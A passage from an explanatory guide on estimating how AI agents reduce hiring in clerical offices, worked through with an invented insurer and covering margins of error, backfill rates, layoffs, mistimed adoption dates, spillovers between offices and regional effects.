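An analyst who looked only at the adopting offices before and after would conclude that the agent cut hiring by 2.0. That overstates the effect by 0.6, the amount hiring fell in offices with no agent, perhaps because business was slow. The agent reduced headcount by 1.3 posts a quarter in each adopting office, or about five over the year. Across the 20 offices, that is roughly 100 posts.

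The rates should use the number of clerks on the day the agent arrived as a fixed denominator. If the denominator shrinks with the offices, the rates can appear to recover, as the hiring rate in the government records did.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. If hires are independent events, a count of hires varies by chance by about its square root. Over the two years, the four counts behind the estimate are 480, 320, 480 and 432, which add up to 1,712. The square root is about 41 hires, and with 2,000 clerks in each group for four quarters, that is 0.5 per 100 clerks per quarter. The effect on hires is therefore −1.4 with a standard error of about 0.5, which gives a plausible range of about −2.4 to −0.4. With only one quarter on each side, the standard error would be 1.0, and the insurer could not rule out zero effect. Real offices often hire in batches, which makes the margin wider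 still.

### Missing growth, unfilled departures and layoffs

Without the agent, each adopting office would have made 5.4 hires and had 4.7 separations a quarter, growing by 0.7 clerks. Instead it made 4.0 hires and had 4.6 separations, shrinking by 0.6. The gap of 1.3 consists of 0.7 new posts the office would have added and 0.6 existing posts it did not refill after clerks left.

To find out how many of the 0.6 were layoffs, the insurer must separate layoffs from quits and retirements. Suppose layoffs rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the adopting offices and stayed at 0.5 in the others. The agent then caused 0.1 layoffs per quarter, even though total separations fell, because quits fell by more. If each extra layoff removed a post, the effect breaks down like this:

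| Invented insurer, effect of the agent | Posts lost per 100 clerks per quarter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Growth hires the office did not make | 0.7 | 54% |
| Quits and retirements it did not refill | 0.5 | 38% |
| Layoffs | 0.1 | 8% |
| All | 1.3 | 100% |

Hires fell by 1.4, slightly more than the number of lost posts, because fewer people left and 0.1 fewer posts needed refilling.

The layoff figure is the least reliable in the table. Layoffs are rare, and with 2,000 clerks in each group, the 0.1 estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. The insurer would need roughly 21,000 clerks in each group to detect an effect that small. A firm could therefore correctly report "no significant effect on layoffs" even if it had laid people off because of AI, so it should publish the margin of error with the finding.

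The split also goes wrong if the insurer calculates it from group averages. If one office grows by three clerks while another shrinks by three, the average shows no growth and no unfilled departures. The analyst should do the subtraction office by office and average the results. For an office with H hires and S separations,

backfills = the smaller of H and S

growth hires = H − S, if the office grew

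unfilled departures = S − H, if it shrank

### The backfill rate and replacement hiring

The backfill rate is the share of departures that an employer refills. In the invented insurer, if every office matches its group's average, the adopting offices refill 4.0 of 4.6 departures, or 87 percent, and the comparison offices refill all of theirs. Recruitment takes time, so an office should count a departure as unfilled only after a fixed period, such as six months. Otherwise it would count recent departures as lost posts while it was still recruiting.

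Research on replacement hiring gives some idea of how often employers normally replace workers who leave. *Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019) used a yearly survey of 7,500 to 15,000 German employers that asked about the last vacancy each had filled. Between 2000 and 2015, 56 percent of these vacancies replaced someone who had left, about 35 percent were permanent new jobs, and most of the rest met a temporary rise in demand. In a separate panel of West German establishments with at least 50 staff, each additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires in the same year. An employer may therefore leave up to a quarter of its quits unfilled without using AI agents, so a backfill rate below 100 percent is not evidence of automation unless similar offices have a higher rate.

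American establishments also appear to refill posts persistently. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) found that many report no net change in employment, often for years at a time, even though workers keep quitting. If such an establishment stops refilling posts soon after it adopts an AI agent, the change should be easy to spot.

The number of backfills is less informative than the backfill rate, because the number falls whenever fewer people quit. Schoefer and Mercan calculate that if openings to replace leavers had held steady in the Great Recession, American job openings would have fallen by about 20 percent instead of 30 percent. At the invented insurer's comparison offices, half of the fall in hiring happened because fewer clerks left.

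US employer records already include a measure of replacement hiring. The Census Bureau's *LEHD Public Use Schema*, a guide to its files on employers and workers, lists "replacement hires" and a "replacement hiring rate". An analyst can get much the same number of replacement hires by subtracting the jobs that growing employers added from the number of hires still in their jobs at the end of the quarter. But these records don't include occupations. If ten clerks leave an insurer and it hires ten data engineers instead in the same quarter, the measure counts ten replacement hires, even though the clerical jobs are gone.

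The German question has a different gap, since it covers only vacancies that employers filled. A statistical office could instead ask each employer about the last person who left, including what that person did, whether anyone took over the post, and if not, who or what does the work now. The survey could then count avoided backfills. It would still miss new positions that employers decided not to add, because no one had left them.

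### Weak demand or scarce applicants

Hires can also fall because an office can't find clerks. Job advertisements and the time it takes to fill the jobs help distinguish such a shortage from a fall in demand.

| What changed at the office | Advertisements | Time to fill a post |
|---|---|---|
| It wants fewer clerks | Fewer | The same or shorter |
| Suitable applicants are scarce | The same or more | Longer |
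| It wants a rarer kind of clerk | Fewer or the same, with new requirements | Longer |

At the firms in the Copilot study, advertisements for technical jobs fell while the time to fill them hardly changed, which points to weaker demand. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey's analysis of hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, such as basic administration and data entry. This is rare evidence on clerical hiring across many countries. The decline fits a fall in demand, but a count of postings without the time to fill them can't rule out other reasons for advertising less.

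Measuring time to fill only for filled posts leaves out every vacancy the office withdrew, including those it withdrew because the agent took over the work. The office should therefore log each cancelled vacancy with the date and the reason.

### Anticipation and wrong dates

Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and other firms have known weaknesses. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) discusses how hard it is to separate the effects of AI from firms' choice to adopt it, poor measurement, anticipation, and effects that spread through the wider economy. Randomly choosing which offices get the agent solves the first of these problems but not the other three.

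If firms cut hiring before the agent arrives, the estimated effect will be too small. Suppose managers at the invented insurer heard about the agent a year ahead and cut hiring in the adopting offices from 6.0 to 5.0. Hiring then falls by only 1.0 when the agent arrives, and after subtracting the comparison offices' 0.6, the estimated effect is −0.4 instead of −1.4. The baseline should therefore end before managers first discussed the purchase. But an earlier baseline may include other changes, such as the 2021 hiring boom, so the analyst should show results by quarter, not just one average. Raymond and Dillon's estimates also assume that firms did not adjust early. Firms bought Copilot at a steady rate before the reviews, which suggests they were not timing purchases around that date, though some may still have held back on hiring.

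A wrong date has a similar effect. If the insurer counts from the day it signed the contract and the agent starts work six months later, the agent is absent for half of the "after" year, and an effect of −1.4 shows up as −0.7. Recording the start too late also makes the estimate too small, because some of the agent's effect falls in the baseline. Most dating errors therefore understate avoided hiring, so a finding of no effect deserves as much suspicion as a finding of a large effect.

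### Work that moves and offices that affect each other

The estimate should include contractor spending because an office can change its use of contractors before it changes its payroll. An insurer can track this spending through its agency invoices, much as Stevens tracked firms' spending on freelancers. A clerk in the earlier example costs $60,000 a year, or $15,000 a quarter. If adopting offices cut agency spending by $22,500 per 100 clerks in the first quarter, they cut the equivalent of 1.5 clerks, more than the 1.3 posts that disappeared from the payroll. If agency spending rose instead, perhaps to pay people to check the agent's decisions, some of the lost posts only moved to another employer.

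Work can also move abroad within the same firm, which an analyst who counts only domestic clerks can't check for. Raymond and Dillon checked by comparing hiring in firms' home countries with hiring in India, the firms' main offshore engineering hub. They found no shift towards India, where the hiring slowdown looked, if anything, somewhat steeper.

Output shows whether customers moved. If the adopting offices settled 1 percent fewer claims than they would have without the agent, they would need about one clerk fewer per 100 for that reason alone, and most of a 1.3-post gap could be lost business. Adjusting the estimate for output could remove part of the agent's effect, because the agent may have caused the change in output by annoying customers or by letting the office take on more of them. Reporting both the headcount effect and the number of clerks per 1,000 claims avoids that problem.

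Another difficulty is that adopting offices can affect hiring in the comparison offices. A clerk whose work the agent now does may transfer to a comparison office, which then hires one fewer person from outside. This probably happened with the office computers of the 1950s.

Quits also link hiring across offices, even at different firms. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement Hiring Means Job Vacancies Beget More Vacancies* describes a model by Elsby and colleagues in which vacancies at some firms lead to more hiring at others, because each recruit may leave a job that someone else must fill. A fall in vacancies at adopting offices should therefore reduce quits and replacement hiring elsewhere, as in the earlier example of a general hiring freeze.

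At the invented insurer, suppose that half of the 0.6 fall in hiring at the comparison offices came from their links to the adopting offices, and the other 0.3 from slow business. The agent would have cut hiring by 1.7 at the adopting offices and by 0.3 at the comparison offices, or 2.0 in all for each 100 clerks with the agent. The standard calculation would still give 1.4, while the crude before-and-after figure of 2.0 would be correct by coincidence. Analysts can look for this effect by comparing offices that exchange staff with the adopters, or compete with them for recruits, with offices too far away to do either. If hiring fell more at the nearby offices, the analyst should use the distant ones as the comparison.

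### From offices to the whole economy

Suppose a fifth of a region's clerks work in offices with AI agents, and the agents reduce hiring there by 1.3 posts per 100 clerks per quarter. The regional reduction is then 0.26 posts per 100 clerks per quarter, provided the employers of the other four-fifths hire as they would have anyway. But some of those employers may recruit clerks whom the adopters turned away, which would make the regional loss smaller. Others may lose customers to the adopters, whose claims handling is now cheaper, and then need fewer clerks. Raymond and Dillon warn that, for these reasons, their firm-level estimates could differ from the market-wide effect in either direction.

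Schoefer and Mercan's review of 15 studies found that when some employers sharply reduced their demand for workers, others in the same local labour market did not expand in the short run. This suggests the simple multiplication may be a fair guide to the harm for the first year or two. Over a longer period it could badly overstate the harm, since young women in the cities that switched to dial telephones found other jobs, though some of those jobs paid less.

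A researcher can measure the regional effect by comparing regions where many clerks work in adopting offices with regions where few do, much as the telephone study compared cities. Each region's total then includes hires and losses at neighbouring firms. But there are far fewer regions than offices, so the estimates are noisier, and the regions that adopt first may differ from the rest in other ways.

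Counting by region also includes firms that did not exist before the agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note early evidence that start-ups built around AI may be leaner and employ more senior staff. An insurer that opens in 2026 with a claims agent and eight clerks has no earlier hiring rate, so the office-by-office method has no baseline for it. If it takes business from an insurer with 80 clerks, the loss appears only in the older firm's records, as a fall in demand.
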